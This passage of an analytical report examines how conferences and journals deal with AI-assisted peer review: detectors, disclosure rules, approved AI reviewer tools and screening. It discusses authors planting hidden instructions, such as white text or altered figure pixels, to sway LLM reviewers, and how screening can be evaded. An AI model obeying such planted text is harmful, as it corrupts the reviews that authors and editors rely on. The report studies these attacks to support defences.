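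Human checks are also less useful for detectors than for watermarks. Anyone can confirm that a review contains the two phrases used as a watermark, but nobody can confirm from the wording alone that an LLM wrote it. ICLR therefore used detectors only to decide which reviews its senior committee members should examine. Saha and colleagues observe that conferences usually act only on evidence others can verify, such as a reference to a nonexistent paper.

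### Detectors work better on whole papers

NeurIPS has policed AI use in papers more strictly than conferences usually police it in reviews. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required people to write the papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. The organisers ran the AI detector Pangram on the submissions and rejected 178 (18.4%), normally without appeal. They asked for proof that another 123 complied with the rule (NeurIPS, 2026).

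A paper contains much more text for a detector to analyse than a review does. Pangram divides a long text into passages and classifies each one separately, and the organisers looked at the share of passages it flagged. A typical review in Saha and colleagues' test had about 350 words and fitted mostly into a single passage, so one mistake was enough for a false accusation. If each passage in a 20-passage paper had an independent 3% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least half being wrongly flagged would be less than one in ten billion.

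However, the errors may not be independent. If an author's style leads to a false alarm in one passage, it may well do so in the next. Saha and colleagues point out that their results can't settle this. NeurIPS's comparison with 159 papers that another conference accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT, is somewhat reassuring. Pangram flagged fewer than half of the passages in each of those papers.

The organisers also shortened the passages from the usual 250–350 words to about 100, so that a few AI-written sentences were less likely to count against a whole page. They rejected 77 papers because Pangram had flagged at least 90% of the text. They rejected another 79 with at least 80% flagged, but only if there was other evidence, such as an author with another rejected submission. For the last 22, they required only half the text to be flagged, because the authors had said they used no AI or hadn't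 answered the question.

Authors who could appeal had to submit a version history showing that they had developed the paper's content before using AI, that the AI's edits added nothing of substance, and that they had checked the result. The organisers expect such records to become standard. Reviewers could keep them too. If a conference accused a reviewer of delegating a review they had only polished with AI, a version history would be better evidence than any detector's score.

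## Would mandatory disclosure reduce manipulation?

An institution can require people to declare AI use instead of trying to detect it. An editor who knows that an LLM helped with a review can recheck the review or give it less weight, but disclosure doesn't make the LLM any harder to manipulate. Reviewers have declared very little AI use so far, even to journals that ask every reviewer. No study has measured manipulation before and after an institution began requiring disclosure, so the case for requiring it depends on which steps of an attack it would affect and how many people would comply.

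### The rules in 2026

Kim and colleagues sorted the 2025 and 2026 reviewing rules of conferences and journals into four kinds. The table also includes *Science*, PLOS and Wiley, whose rules Hoch (2025) summarises in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review*, along with two research funders and the quantum computing conference QIP.

| What reviewers may do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Use no AI | CVPR, ECCV, AISTATS, *Science*, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
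| Improve or translate their own wording | CHI and other ACM conferences, *Nature*, PNAS, PLOS, Wiley |
| Also get help with concepts, proofs or background | NeurIPS 2025, TMLR, ACL Rolling Review, the Swiss National Science Foundation |
| Use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the review | ICLR, COLM, QIP |

In 2026, ICLR and COLM, a conference on language models, required reviewers to disclose any use of AI, "whether cosmetic or not". QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing* provides a field on the review form where reviewers describe how and how much they used AI.

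Funders disagree about whether reviewers may use AI. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) banned it completely, and NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) repeats the ban. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *New guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence in peer reviews* allow AI to assist reviewers but not to replace their judgment.

The European Research Council (ERC) takes a middle position. It used to forbid any outside help with evaluating proposals, but in March 2026 it announced that reviewers could make limited use of AI (ERC, 2026). They still may not use it to summarise a proposal, judge its merit or draft an evaluation. According to *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, 2026), a reviewer who delegates "understanding or evaluating" a proposal to an AI system violates the principle of non-delegation. ICML's permissive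 policy, by contrast, let reviewers use an LLM to understand papers.

Large publishers such as Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley have separate rules on when authors must declare AI use, as He and Bu (2025) note in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*.

Most of the reviewing rules protect confidentiality and human judgment. Hoch also lists manipulation as a risk, but the example is paper mills (businesses that sell fake research), not authors who plant text for a model. Some confidentiality rules do protect against planted text, but only by accident. ACM's conferences and the ERC forbid reviewers from giving submitted text to an outside AI system. If reviewers obey, hidden instructions never reach a model. A disclosure rule doesn't provide this protection, because a reviewer who uploads the paper and declares it has complied.

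ICLR has since made its disclosure rule much stricter. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, which covers the 2027 conference, requires anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit part of a review to also submit their own written assessment and their exchanges with the LLM. The organisers may compare these with the final review and treat a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation. They also suggest that reviewers skip the LLM and submit their original text.

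### Separate bans on planted text

Conferences also forbid authors to plant instructions in their papers, whatever reviewers do. NeurIPS prohibits prompt injection and any other attempt to manipulate reviewing. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains that if a paper contains such hidden text, ICML can reject every paper by any of its authors, including senior researchers who knew nothing about the text.

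That penalty considerably weakens an author's incentive to plant a hidden prompt. In the earlier example, the prompt added one percentage point to a paper's 27% chance of acceptance, so planting it was worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught was below about 3.6%. If the author has four other papers under review with the same 27% chance, and ICML would reject all five, that threshold falls to about 0.7%. The penalty deters hidden prompts even if no reviewer discloses using AI, because ICML can scan the files, but it does little against presentation gaming.

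ICLR's rule for 2026 could discourage disclosure. If hidden text in a paper leads to a positive AI-written review, ICLR treats this as collusion and holds both the author and the reviewer accountable. The organisers reason that reviewers are responsible for whatever the LLM produces. A reviewer who declares that an LLM wrote the review therefore supplies part of the evidence against themselves, even if they never knew about the hidden text. A reviewer who discovers after submitting that a hidden prompt influenced the review has good reason not to report it.

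### Which steps disclosure would change

How disclosure affects the five steps of an attack depends on who learns about the AI use. The table compares a reviewer who tells only the editor with an institution that announces in advance which model its reviewers will use.

| Step | Reviewer tells the editor | Institution names the model in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer delegates | Less often, if declaring is a nuisance | More often, if reviewers take it as encouragement |
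| Text reaches the model | No change | More often, since the author can test the file |
| Text sways the answer | No change | More often, since the author can adapt the text |
| Reviewer keeps the answer | Perhaps less often | Perhaps less often |
| Institution overlooks it | Less often, if the editor acts | Less often, if the editor acts |

A reviewer's private statement to the journal that they used an LLM doesn't help an author decide whether to add a prompt, because the reviewer makes it after the paper is submitted. The exception is when the journal passes the statement on to the author and then sends the revised manuscript to the same reviewer, since the author then knows that a prompt is worth adding. The prompt in the paper that Taylor & Francis retracted in 2026 was added during revision.

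Either kind of disclosure could make the reviewer more careful, because someone who has to declare the LLM's help may expect questions about it. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it in reviewers.

### Reworking the formula

In the original formula for an author's expected gain, u was the chance that the institution overlooks a swayed review. With a disclosure duty, this chance depends on whether the reviewer declared the AI use. Let q be the share of affected reviewers who declare it, u₁ the chance that the institution overlooks an undeclared case, and u₂ the chance that it overlooks a declared one. The other letters keep their meanings:

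expected gain = d × r × s × k × [(1 − q) × u₁ + q × u₂] × B − (c × L)

The values in the next table are all assumptions, chosen so that hidden AI use gives roughly the 5% success rate of the earlier example. They illustrate how the parts interact and don't estimate how often real attacks work. The assumed chance of overlooking a swayed review is 90% if the reviewer hides the AI use and 50% if they declare it.

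| Situation | Delegates (d) | Reaches model (r) | Sways it (s) | Reviewer keeps it (k) | Overlooked | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden use | 30% | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% | 5.3% |
| Private disclosure, all comply | 30% | 70% | 40% | 70% | 50% | 2.9% |
| Private disclosure, one in ten complies | 30% | 70% | 40% | 70% | 86% | 5.1% |
| Model named in advance, all comply | 30% | 90% | 60% | 70% | 50% | 5.7% |

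With full compliance, private disclosure nearly halves the success rate of manipulation. The proportional reduction depends only on the last assumption, because the other four probabilities are the same with or without disclosure. If only one reviewer in ten complies, mandatory disclosure barely lowers the success rate.

Naming the model cancels the benefit in this example. The editor catches more swayed reviews, but the author can test the hidden text on the same model and reword it until it works. The rise from 40% to 60% is a guess, but some rise is likely because, in the experiments described earlier, prompts that researchers had refined by trial and error raised scores much more than prompts copied from real preprints. The success rate would double if the announcement led twice as many reviewers to use the model.

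A vaguer announcement reveals less that authors could exploit. ICML announced that some reviewers could use LLMs of their own choice, which confirmed what most authors already suspected but gave them no particular model to test against.

Disclosure barely affects the penalty term, c × L. A declaration of AI use might prompt an editor to search the file for hidden text, but an institution can search every file anyway.

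### What an editor can do with a declaration

The assumption that an editor catches half of the declared cases is optimistic if reviewers only have to declare whether they used AI. Under ICML's permissive policy, 91.5% of surveyed reviewers had used an LLM, while 14.8% had asked one for the paper's strengths or weaknesses. If everyone who used an LLM had declared it, only about one declaration in six would have come from a reviewer who asked for strengths or weaknesses. An area chair can't discount nine reviews in ten, and would soon learn to ignore the declarations.

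A useful declaration has to distinguish using an LLM to polish a review from using it to judge the paper. ICLR's requirement for 2027 does this best, because the organisers can see what the reviewer thought before the LLM contributed. If a reviewer described a paper as weak in their own notes but praised it in the final review, the organisers would know that something had changed the reviewer's opinion. They could catch a swayed review this way even if nobody had found the hidden text, provided the reviewer formed a view before using the LLM.

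A reviewer could have an LLM write the "original" assessment too, which ICLR forbids. Detectors may be more useful on these assessments than on finished reviews, because ICLR wants the assessments unpolished and the best detectors mostly go wrong on polished text. However, a reviewer who doesn't declare any AI use doesn't have to submit a separate assessment, so the requirement makes more work for people who admit using an LLM than for people who hide it.

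The declaration also has to reach the person who weighs the review. According to ICML's policy, the conference hid from area chairs and authors which AI rules it had given each reviewer. This prevented area chairs from favouring one group in the experiment, but they also couldn't tell which reviewers were allowed to upload the paper. ICLR's 2027 policy mentions senior area chairs and program chairs as possible readers of the original assessments. If ordinary area chairs can't see these assessments, they will have to rely on their seniors to notice a problem.

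Private disclosure is harder to arrange outside peer review. A conference can keep a reviewer's statement from the author, but the students who have the strongest claim to know whether a teacher marks with ChatGPT could also exploit the answer. Litigants are in the same position with courts. A teacher could instead tell only the school, which could then check some of the marks without helping students plant text to influence the AI, but this wouldn't satisfy a student who wants to know who read the essay.

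### How many reviewers comply

ICLR 2026 should be the best test, because it required 18,054 reviewers to disclose any LLM use and published their reviews. But ICLR doesn't report in its retrospective how many disclosed it, so the disclosures can't be compared with the 21% of reviews that the detector company Pangram classified as fully AI-generated.

The organisers' enforcement also didn't test compliance. They ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had classified as entirely AI-generated, and the area chairs treated this as one sign of possible low quality. In effect, this gave them much of the warning that disclosure was supposed to provide, whether or not the reviewer had been honest.

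The JAMA Network reminds reviewers of its rules when it invites them and asks about AI use when they submit a review. From July 2023 to March 2025, 0.7% of reviewers reported any (Rahkola and Gray, 2025, *Assessing AI Policies in Scientific Publishing*). *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, a study of 13 of the network's journals by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, found the highest rate, 0.9%, at *JAMA Network Open*. Perlis and colleagues think people probably under-reported their use.

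No one has published a detector's estimate for the same reviews, but one exists for another medical publisher, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, found AI-generated text in 4.8% of the reviews AACR journals received in 2024. If JAMA's reviewers used AI at a similar rate, only about one in seven of those who used it declared it. The comparison is rough, because the journals differ and one figure is a share of reviewers while the other is a share of reviews. The gap could easily be larger, since a detector misses reviewers who used an LLM only to understand the paper.

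JAMA's question is also awkward to answer honestly, because disclosing AI use can draw attention to a possible breach of the rules. The network forbids reviewers to enter any part of the manuscript or their review into a chatbot, but some of those who declared AI use said that it had helped them check a paper's methodology. Annette Flanagin, an editor at the network, pointed out that they may have entered something they shouldn't have.

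### How many authors comply

There is much more evidence about authors, who must disclose AI use at most large journals. He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgments sections of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but even then about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

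The ratio of 40 to 1 doesn't measure how many authors broke a rule. The method estimates how much AI-written text a large group of papers contains, so it can't identify individual authors who used a chatbot to fix grammar, which some journals allow without disclosure. Some authors may also have disclosed their AI use in a cover letter or on the submission form. He and Bu also caution that some journals may have introduced their policies too recently to have much effect on published papers.

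In one comparison, AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy. Around 70% of the journals had a policy, and those journals published two thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use, which is roughly what one would expect if the policies had no effect on disclosure.

Other medical publishers report similar gaps:

- At 49 journals of the BMJ Group, 5.7% of 25,114 submissions disclosed AI use, whereas earlier studies had suggested rates of 28% to 76%, according to AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*.
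- At the AACR, fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use although the publisher required it, as Price (2025) reports in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

Computer scientists disclose far more. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found a disclosure statement in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR had asked for disclosure in both the paper and the submission form, and had threatened to reject papers that made extensive use of LLMs without saying so.

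For 2027, ICLR made a section on AI use compulsory in every paper. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read 160 of these sections for *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, and none of them reported using no AI. Authors who used AI can stay silent when a statement is optional, but a compulsory section forces them to either admit it or write something false. Reviewers might respond similarly to a compulsory field, although JAMA's compulsory question has produced very few admissions. That may be because JAMA mostly forbids reviewers to use AI, whereas ICLR lets authors use it.

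A high rate of disclosure doesn't guarantee useful information. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure most necessary when AI had helped design the research or had done most of the work. Disclosure statements in papers mostly mentioned polishing text and editing code, which the respondents thought less necessary to disclose. If reviewers follow the same pattern, they will disclose that an LLM corrected their grammar but not that it suggested the score.

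Vague rules make this easier. Of the 65 leading computer science conferences that Mohapatra and Pruthi examined, 35 had a disclosure policy for authors, and 29 of those borrowed closely from one of four professional societies. None of the four specified what details a disclosure statement should contain.

### What disclosure costs

Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who disclose using AI are trusted less, and Reif and colleagues (2025) found that people known to use it seem less competent. Leysen and colleagues cite both studies and an exception, in which machine learning experts rated research abstracts more highly when they knew which ones an LLM had written or edited than when they had to guess.

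Leysen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers penalise disclosure too. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the statement about AI use. The stated use was either none; help with writing, code or research; an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments; or an AI that did everything. Six AI models then wrote 23,652 reviews.

| What the statement described | Change in rating compared with no AI (0–10 scale) |
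|---|---|
| Help with writing, code or research | −0.07 to +0.13, none statistically significant |
| An AI agent ran the experiments | −0.48 to +0.03, significant for three of six models |
| AI did all the work | −4.12 to −0.22, significant for all six |

The researchers therefore detected no penalty for disclosing ordinary assistance. The penalty for disclosing the use of an agent was small on average but could still determine whether a paper was accepted. In a simulation where a single AI reviewer chose the best 27.4% of papers, the models with a significant penalty rejected between 8 and 18 percentage points more of the papers they would otherwise have accepted when the author admitted to using an agent. Only one author at a time made the admission. If everyone did, all the papers would lose points and the ranking would change less.

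Of the statements that described AI use, only the one in which AI did everything left out a promise that the authors took responsibility. That omission may explain some of its penalty.

These results concern authors, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on reviewers. Authors want their paper accepted, so a lower rating hurts them directly, whereas reviewers usually have little at stake in the paper and may not mind much if an area chair discounts their review. Reviewers do risk their reputation with colleagues who organise the conference and, at ICLR, the rejection of their own papers if the LLM has made something up.

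Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could collect authors' statements without showing them to AI reviewers, which would remove the penalty without giving up transparency. An editor can't set aside a reviewer's declaration in the same way, because the declaration reduces manipulation only if the editor treats the review differently. For disclosure to work, even an honest reviewer who used an LLM carefully must therefore accept some extra suspicion.

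### Do bans teach people to hide?

Supporters of disclosure often argue that a ban hides AI use rather than stopping it. The essay *AI's latest casualty* predicts that reviewers under a ban will go to great lengths to conceal their use of AI, and proposes that they instead disclose how they used it and be ready to provide evidence. Some respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey made the related point that unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

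Others replied that permitted use is a "slippery slope" that would encourage reviewers to be lazy and let the LLM do everything. They argued that if conferences can't police the line between polishing and judging, a complete ban is the only defensible rule, even if some people break it. The prospect of imperfect compliance seems to have changed few survey respondents' minds. Of the 723 who commented on whether it would alter their preferred policy, only 29 said explicitly that it would, and they disagreed about the direction.

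The ICML results give each side some support. Under the ban, a detector found signs of AI in about twice as many reviews as expected from the survey answers, which fits the claim that bans make people hide their AI use. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of reviewers admitted going beyond what it allowed, more than the 22.5% who admitted any use under the ban. At face value, these figures support the claim that allowing some use leads to use beyond the limits. But reviewers under the ban had more reason to lie, so the true difference is probably smaller.

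Replacing a ban on AI with mandatory disclosure would reduce manipulation only if the extra openness outweighed the extra delegation. Among ICML reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, 64.6% of reviews under the permissive policy had signs of AI, compared with 51.8% under the ban, about 1.25 times as many. Suppose a conference replaces its ban with a permissive rule and a disclosure duty, and the kind of delegation that attackers exploit rises by the same factor. Under the assumptions used above, the chance of overlooking a swayed review would have to fall from 90% to 72% to keep manipulation at its old level. For that to happen, about 45% of the affected reviewers would have to declare their AI use.

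The required share would be lower if most of the extra use were harmless polishing, which is likely, and higher if editors did little with the declarations. Either way, JAMA's rate is far too low, and ICLR hasn't published one. A disclosure duty is less risky at a conference that already permits LLMs, because it shouldn't increase LLM use and can hardly make manipulation worse as long as the authors don't see the declarations.

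### The missing before-and-after study

The closest thing to a before-and-after study of mandatory disclosure is a study of a ban. The AACR forbade reviewers to use generative AI in late 2023, and Evanko and Di Natale counted the reviews with AI-generated text before and after. The number fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of the year, then resumed its steady rise. They report a drop of more than 50% in their abstract, but the two counts give about 26%, and with numbers this small, chance could explain it. The study measured only AI use and has no data on whether any author tried to sway a review.

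Several experiments have tested planted text on models, and an ICML experiment compared a ban on AI use with limited permission. None of these varied whether reviewers had to disclose their use of AI. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised experiment that NeurIPS ran in 2026, which assigned volunteers to review without an LLM, with free use of one, or with structured help from one. It compared types of assistance, so it doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure either.

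A conference could test mandatory disclosure without letting anyone manipulate a real decision. It could permit all reviewers to use LLMs, require a random half to declare their use, and hide in every paper a harmless instruction to include two phrases in the review, as ICML did. If a review contained both phrases, a model had probably read the hidden instruction and the reviewer had left the phrases in. If fewer of these reviews came from the reviewers required to declare, the requirement would have made reviewers more careful. The organisers could also count how many of the reviewers who submitted the phrases had declared their LLM use, and check whether area chairs gave their reviews less weight. At ICML, nearly 1,000 reviews under the permissive policy contained the phrases, which would be enough to detect a fairly small difference.

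## Would approved AI tools reduce manipulation?

An approved tool is an AI system that the institution chooses, provides or runs for the judging task. Adopting one ends the secrecy, because everyone knows that a model reads the papers, but the model can still follow instructions planted in them. The institution does gain control over steps that it can't see when a reviewer uses a private chatbot. In the largest trial so far, a conference used that control mainly to improve reviews, and its organisers don't appear to have tested whether authors could manipulate the reviews.

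### What the institution can control

A reviewer who uploads a paper to a chatbot chooses the model, the file and the prompt. An institution that runs its own tool makes these choices once, for every paper.

The institution can start by cleaning the document. One method is to turn each page into a picture and then extract the text with optical character recognition (OCR). White letters on a white page don't show in the picture, so the model shouldn't receive them. The institution can also use a fixed prompt that always asks for weaknesses, a request that probably defeated some of the prompts hidden in real papers.

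If the institution also records everything the model receives and writes, it can investigate later. When someone finds planted text in a paper after the decision, the organisers can look up the AI review and run the model again on the paper without that text. They can't do this for a review pasted from a private chatbot. They can also label the AI's output so that area chairs know which opinions came from a model. Before relying on the system, they can test it with their own attacks.

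### The AAAI-26 pilot

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two by people. The system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits.

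The system first used an OCR model called olmOCR to convert each PDF into text with the equations and tables marked up. OpenAI's GPT-5 then assessed five aspects of the paper in turn: its story (whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run code to check calculations. Next it drafted a review, looked for unsupported claims in the draft, and revised it. Another model, o4-mini, checked the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or missing sections, and the researchers read the ones it flagged.

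These stages made the system better at finding faults. When Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in copies of 120 published papers, the system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. But the stages may not protect against manipulation, because every stage reads the same paper, which gives a hidden instruction several chances to influence the review.

The AI reviews contained no scores and no recommendation to accept or reject, which seem to be the easiest parts of a review to manipulate. In Keuper's experiment, planted sentences could reverse a model's rating while barely changing its summary. Scores from GPT-5 might not have been very useful anyway. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an information scientist's test of six OpenAI models on 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its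 submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, and GPT-5 and o3 accepted about two thirds.

The conference surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, each about one review. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors in the papers. They also thought the AI reviews contained more nitpicking and more technical errors.

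Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. Just 12 of the committee's roughly 1,400 responses about AI reviews came from area chairs, who make the recommendations, so the survey provides little information about them.

The 13.8% figure may understate how much manipulation could affect decisions. An author manipulating an AI review that gives no score would probably try to make it leave out a serious fault, and readers can't report that a criticism they never saw changed their mind. The omission wouldn't stand out either, because almost half of the committee respondents (49.4%) said the AI review had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught.

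### Did AAAI test its system against manipulation?

Biswas and colleagues kept the exact prompts secret to make prompt injection harder. They don't describe any test with planted text, and their quality checks covered other problems. The model that checked the reviews never received the papers, so it could not detect hidden text in them.

The OCR step offered less protection than it could have, since the researchers gave GPT-5 the original PDF alongside the converted text. They had added the step because GPT-5 misread equations and tables. According to the OpenAI documentation they cite, the company's models process both the text extracted from a PDF and images of its pages, so white text that OCR had dropped could still have reached GPT-5 through the original file.

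A conference could keep hidden text from reaching the model by giving it only the OCR text and pictures of the figures. It could also compare the OCR text with the text stored in the PDF. Any sentence in the file that isn't visible on the page is suspicious, so this check doesn't depend on recognising an attack. OCR mistakes would also cause some mismatches, so a person would have to review them.

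AAAI could still check whether its AI review system was manipulated, because it saved logs from every stage. The organisers could search the papers for hidden text, remove it, have the system review those papers again, and compare the new reviews with the originals. This would show how often real authors tried to manipulate an official AI reviewer and how often they succeeded, which a laboratory experiment can't show.

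A newer system suggests that careful design of the reviewing process isn't enough to prevent manipulation. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) presents a tool that works through a manuscript in detail before it writes anything. The tool was good at finding logical contradictions that the researchers had inserted into papers, but they also found that it had "persistent vulnerabilities to adversarial manipulation".

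### Tools that help reviewers write

Other conferences have given reviewers AI help with the reviews they write themselves. This limits what an author can gain by planting text in a paper, and in one case the model never receives that text.

ICLR introduced an approved AI tool for reviewers in 2025. It checked submitted reviews for vague or unprofessional comments and emailed suggestions, which reviewers were free to ignore. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of these emails. The reviewer had written that the paper might not suit the conference, and the email suggested specifying which aspects didn't fit. In a randomised trial of more than 20,000 reviews, 43% received suggestions, and about a quarter of the reviewers who received them revised their reviews.

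The timing is a safeguard because the reviewer recorded an opinion before the AI was involved. If a revised review were much kinder, the organisers could compare it with the original. Under its disclosure rule for 2027, ICLR tries to get the same protection by asking reviewers who use an LLM to provide an assessment they wrote themselves.

Such a tool can still introduce its own bias. All three comments in the email were criticisms of the paper. If a tool prompts reviewers to justify their objections much more often than their praise, some reviewers will drop an objection to save themselves the trouble, which would benefit authors even if they planted nothing.

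ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main conferences on language processing, limits its tool to commenting on what reviewers have written. *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) explains that reviewers can paste the weaknesses section of a draft review into REVAS, which comments on matters such as whether each point is specific and verifiable. It suggests no content or scores. In March 2026, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. By May, it could also recognise 10 of the 17 lazy arguments that the guidelines warn reviewers about, such as complaining that a method is too simple.

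REVAS never receives the paper, so a hidden instruction can reach it only if the reviewer copies the instruction into the review. It also runs on a university's own computers, which avoids the breach of confidentiality that a public chatbot causes. But it doesn't help the reviewer understand the paper, which is the most time-consuming part of the job. A reviewer who is short of time may use REVAS for the wording and ChatGPT for everything else.

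The randomised NeurIPS experiment of 2026 tested a tool that helps reviewers with the paper itself. It compared reviewing without an LLM, with free use of one, and with structured help. NeurIPS built the LLM into the reviewing website and logged everything reviewers typed and received. Area chairs rated the reviews without knowing how the reviewers had produced them. The organisers don't seem to have published any results yet.

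Researchers could use the NeurIPS logs to learn which requests bring a model's opinion into a review. If reviewers who ask only about a proof reach much the same verdicts as reviewers without AI, a conference could allow those questions and block requests for an overall judgment. The experiment is less suited to measuring manipulation, because it included only papers whose authors had agreed to take part, and an author who had hidden a prompt had reason to refuse.

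### How well does screening work?

The most detailed test of defences comes from Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, who built a benchmark called PaperGuard from 1,136 papers. Their own defence searches a paper piece by piece:

1. It splits the paper into short passages and separate figures.
2. It converts each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for a library of known attacks.
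3. For each known attack, it finds the pieces with the most similar embeddings.
4. It asks an LLM whether any of those pieces is really an instruction to the reviewer.

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings x and a is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, a) = (x · a) / (|x| × |a|)

It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. The last step is meant to protect researchers who study prompt injection, whose papers legitimately quote such instructions.

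The table compares this search with four alternatives on attacks that use text. Some of the attacks had wording that the library didn't contain.

| Defence | Attacked papers caught | Clean papers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial filter for harmful content | 0% | 0% |
| LLM asked to inspect the whole paper | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier that reads overlapping passages | 0% | 35% |
| Classifier that uses one embedding of the paper | 0% | 12% |
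| Piece-by-piece search | 92.9% | 0% |

The commercial filter failed because a request for a positive review isn't the kind of harm it was built to detect. The LLM that inspected whole papers flagged all of them, so its flags couldn't distinguish manipulated papers from the rest.

The exact percentages need some caution. Zhao and colleagues say a third of the papers in their test were clean, so a method that caught no attacks could have been right at most a third of the time. Yet they report 64.5% accuracy for one such method. They also tested the search on 17 of the preprints in which Lin had found hidden prompts. It caught all 17, while GPT-4o, asked to look for manipulation, caught 11. This is good evidence that screening can stop the crude attacks authors have actually used, but nearly all of those authors had copied their wording from each other, so catching all 17 is less impressive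 than it looks.

A search that raised no false alarms in one test could still raise some at a conference. If the true false-alarm rate were one in 1,000, the search would wrongly flag about 23 papers at a conference as large as AAAI-26. That would be manageable if a person read each flagged passage before anyone accused the author.

### What screening can't stop

Figures are harder to protect than text. An attacker can write an instruction inside a chart, or change its pixels in ways too slight to notice but calculated to make a model rate the paper more highly. The PaperGuard search caught 90.3% of manipulated figures. The researchers report a false alarm rate of 0.10 and call it near zero, but it seems to mean 10%, because a method that flagged everything has a rate of 1.00 on the same scale. At AAAI-26, wrongly flagging 10% of papers would have meant about 2,300 false alarms.

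Converting pages to pictures doesn't remove the altered pixels, because they are part of the picture. The researchers calculated these pixel patterns on small open models whose inner workings they could inspect. An author who attacks a commercial model can't calculate a pattern on it directly and has to hope that one designed for another model also works.

Screening doesn't stop presentation gaming, because the paper contains no hidden text to find. Software can't remove a flattering phrase, such as "complementary data regimes" in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, without rewriting the author's argument. An institution that runs its own tool can at least measure the problem by having the tool review several rewordings of the same papers and checking how much the reviews change. It can then warn area chairs not to rely on differences of that size.

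### Will reviewers give up their own chatbots?

An approved tool protects against hidden delegation only if reviewers use it instead of a private chatbot. Verma points out that the AAAI pilot provides no evidence of whether or how the human reviewers used AI on their own. Each paper could have had an official AI review and one or two secret ones.

The best evidence that rules alone won't get reviewers to switch to approved tools is indirect, because it comes from ICML, which didn't provide a tool. Kim and colleagues found that 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban had used an LLM anyway, and that 36.5% of those with limited permission had gone beyond it. Many of them wanted help that approved tools are designed not to give. REVAS doesn't suggest weaknesses, and the AAAI system didn't suggest scores. Logging may also deter these reviewers, because someone who wants a chatbot to write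 the verdict is unlikely to ask for it on a website that records the request.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It uses the assumptions from the earlier table on disclosure, in which hidden text has a 5.3% chance of getting a swayed review past the institution through a reviewer's private chatbot. Suppose the conference adds an official AI review of every paper. The hidden text reaches the official model 90% of the time without screening and 7% of the time with it, about the share that the PaperGuard search missed. It sways the model 40% of the time. A reader then changes their evaluation 14% of the time, as in the AAAI survey, and the institution overlooks the problem half the time. For a paper with one human reviewer, the chances are roughly:

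| Situation | Through private chatbot | Through official tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No official tool | 5.3% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Unscreened tool, nobody gives up their chatbot | 5.3% | 2.5% | 7.8% |
| Unscreened tool, half give it up | 2.6% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| Screened tool, half give it up | 2.6% | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| Everyone gets screened files, nobody gives it up | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

These are illustrations and apply only to hidden text. They are also based on the assumption that a swayed AI review helps the author as much as a swayed human one, although a review without a score probably helps less.

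An AI tool can make manipulation more common if papers aren't screened for hidden text first, because the tool guarantees that a model reads every paper. Screening helps even if no reviewer changes their habits, provided that the conference removes hidden text from the files it sends to reviewers or rejects the papers that contain it. A conference can do that without an AI reviewer and without knowing who is using a chatbot. The case for an approved tool therefore has to be based on the other controls, such as the logs and the fixed prompt.

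### One system, one target

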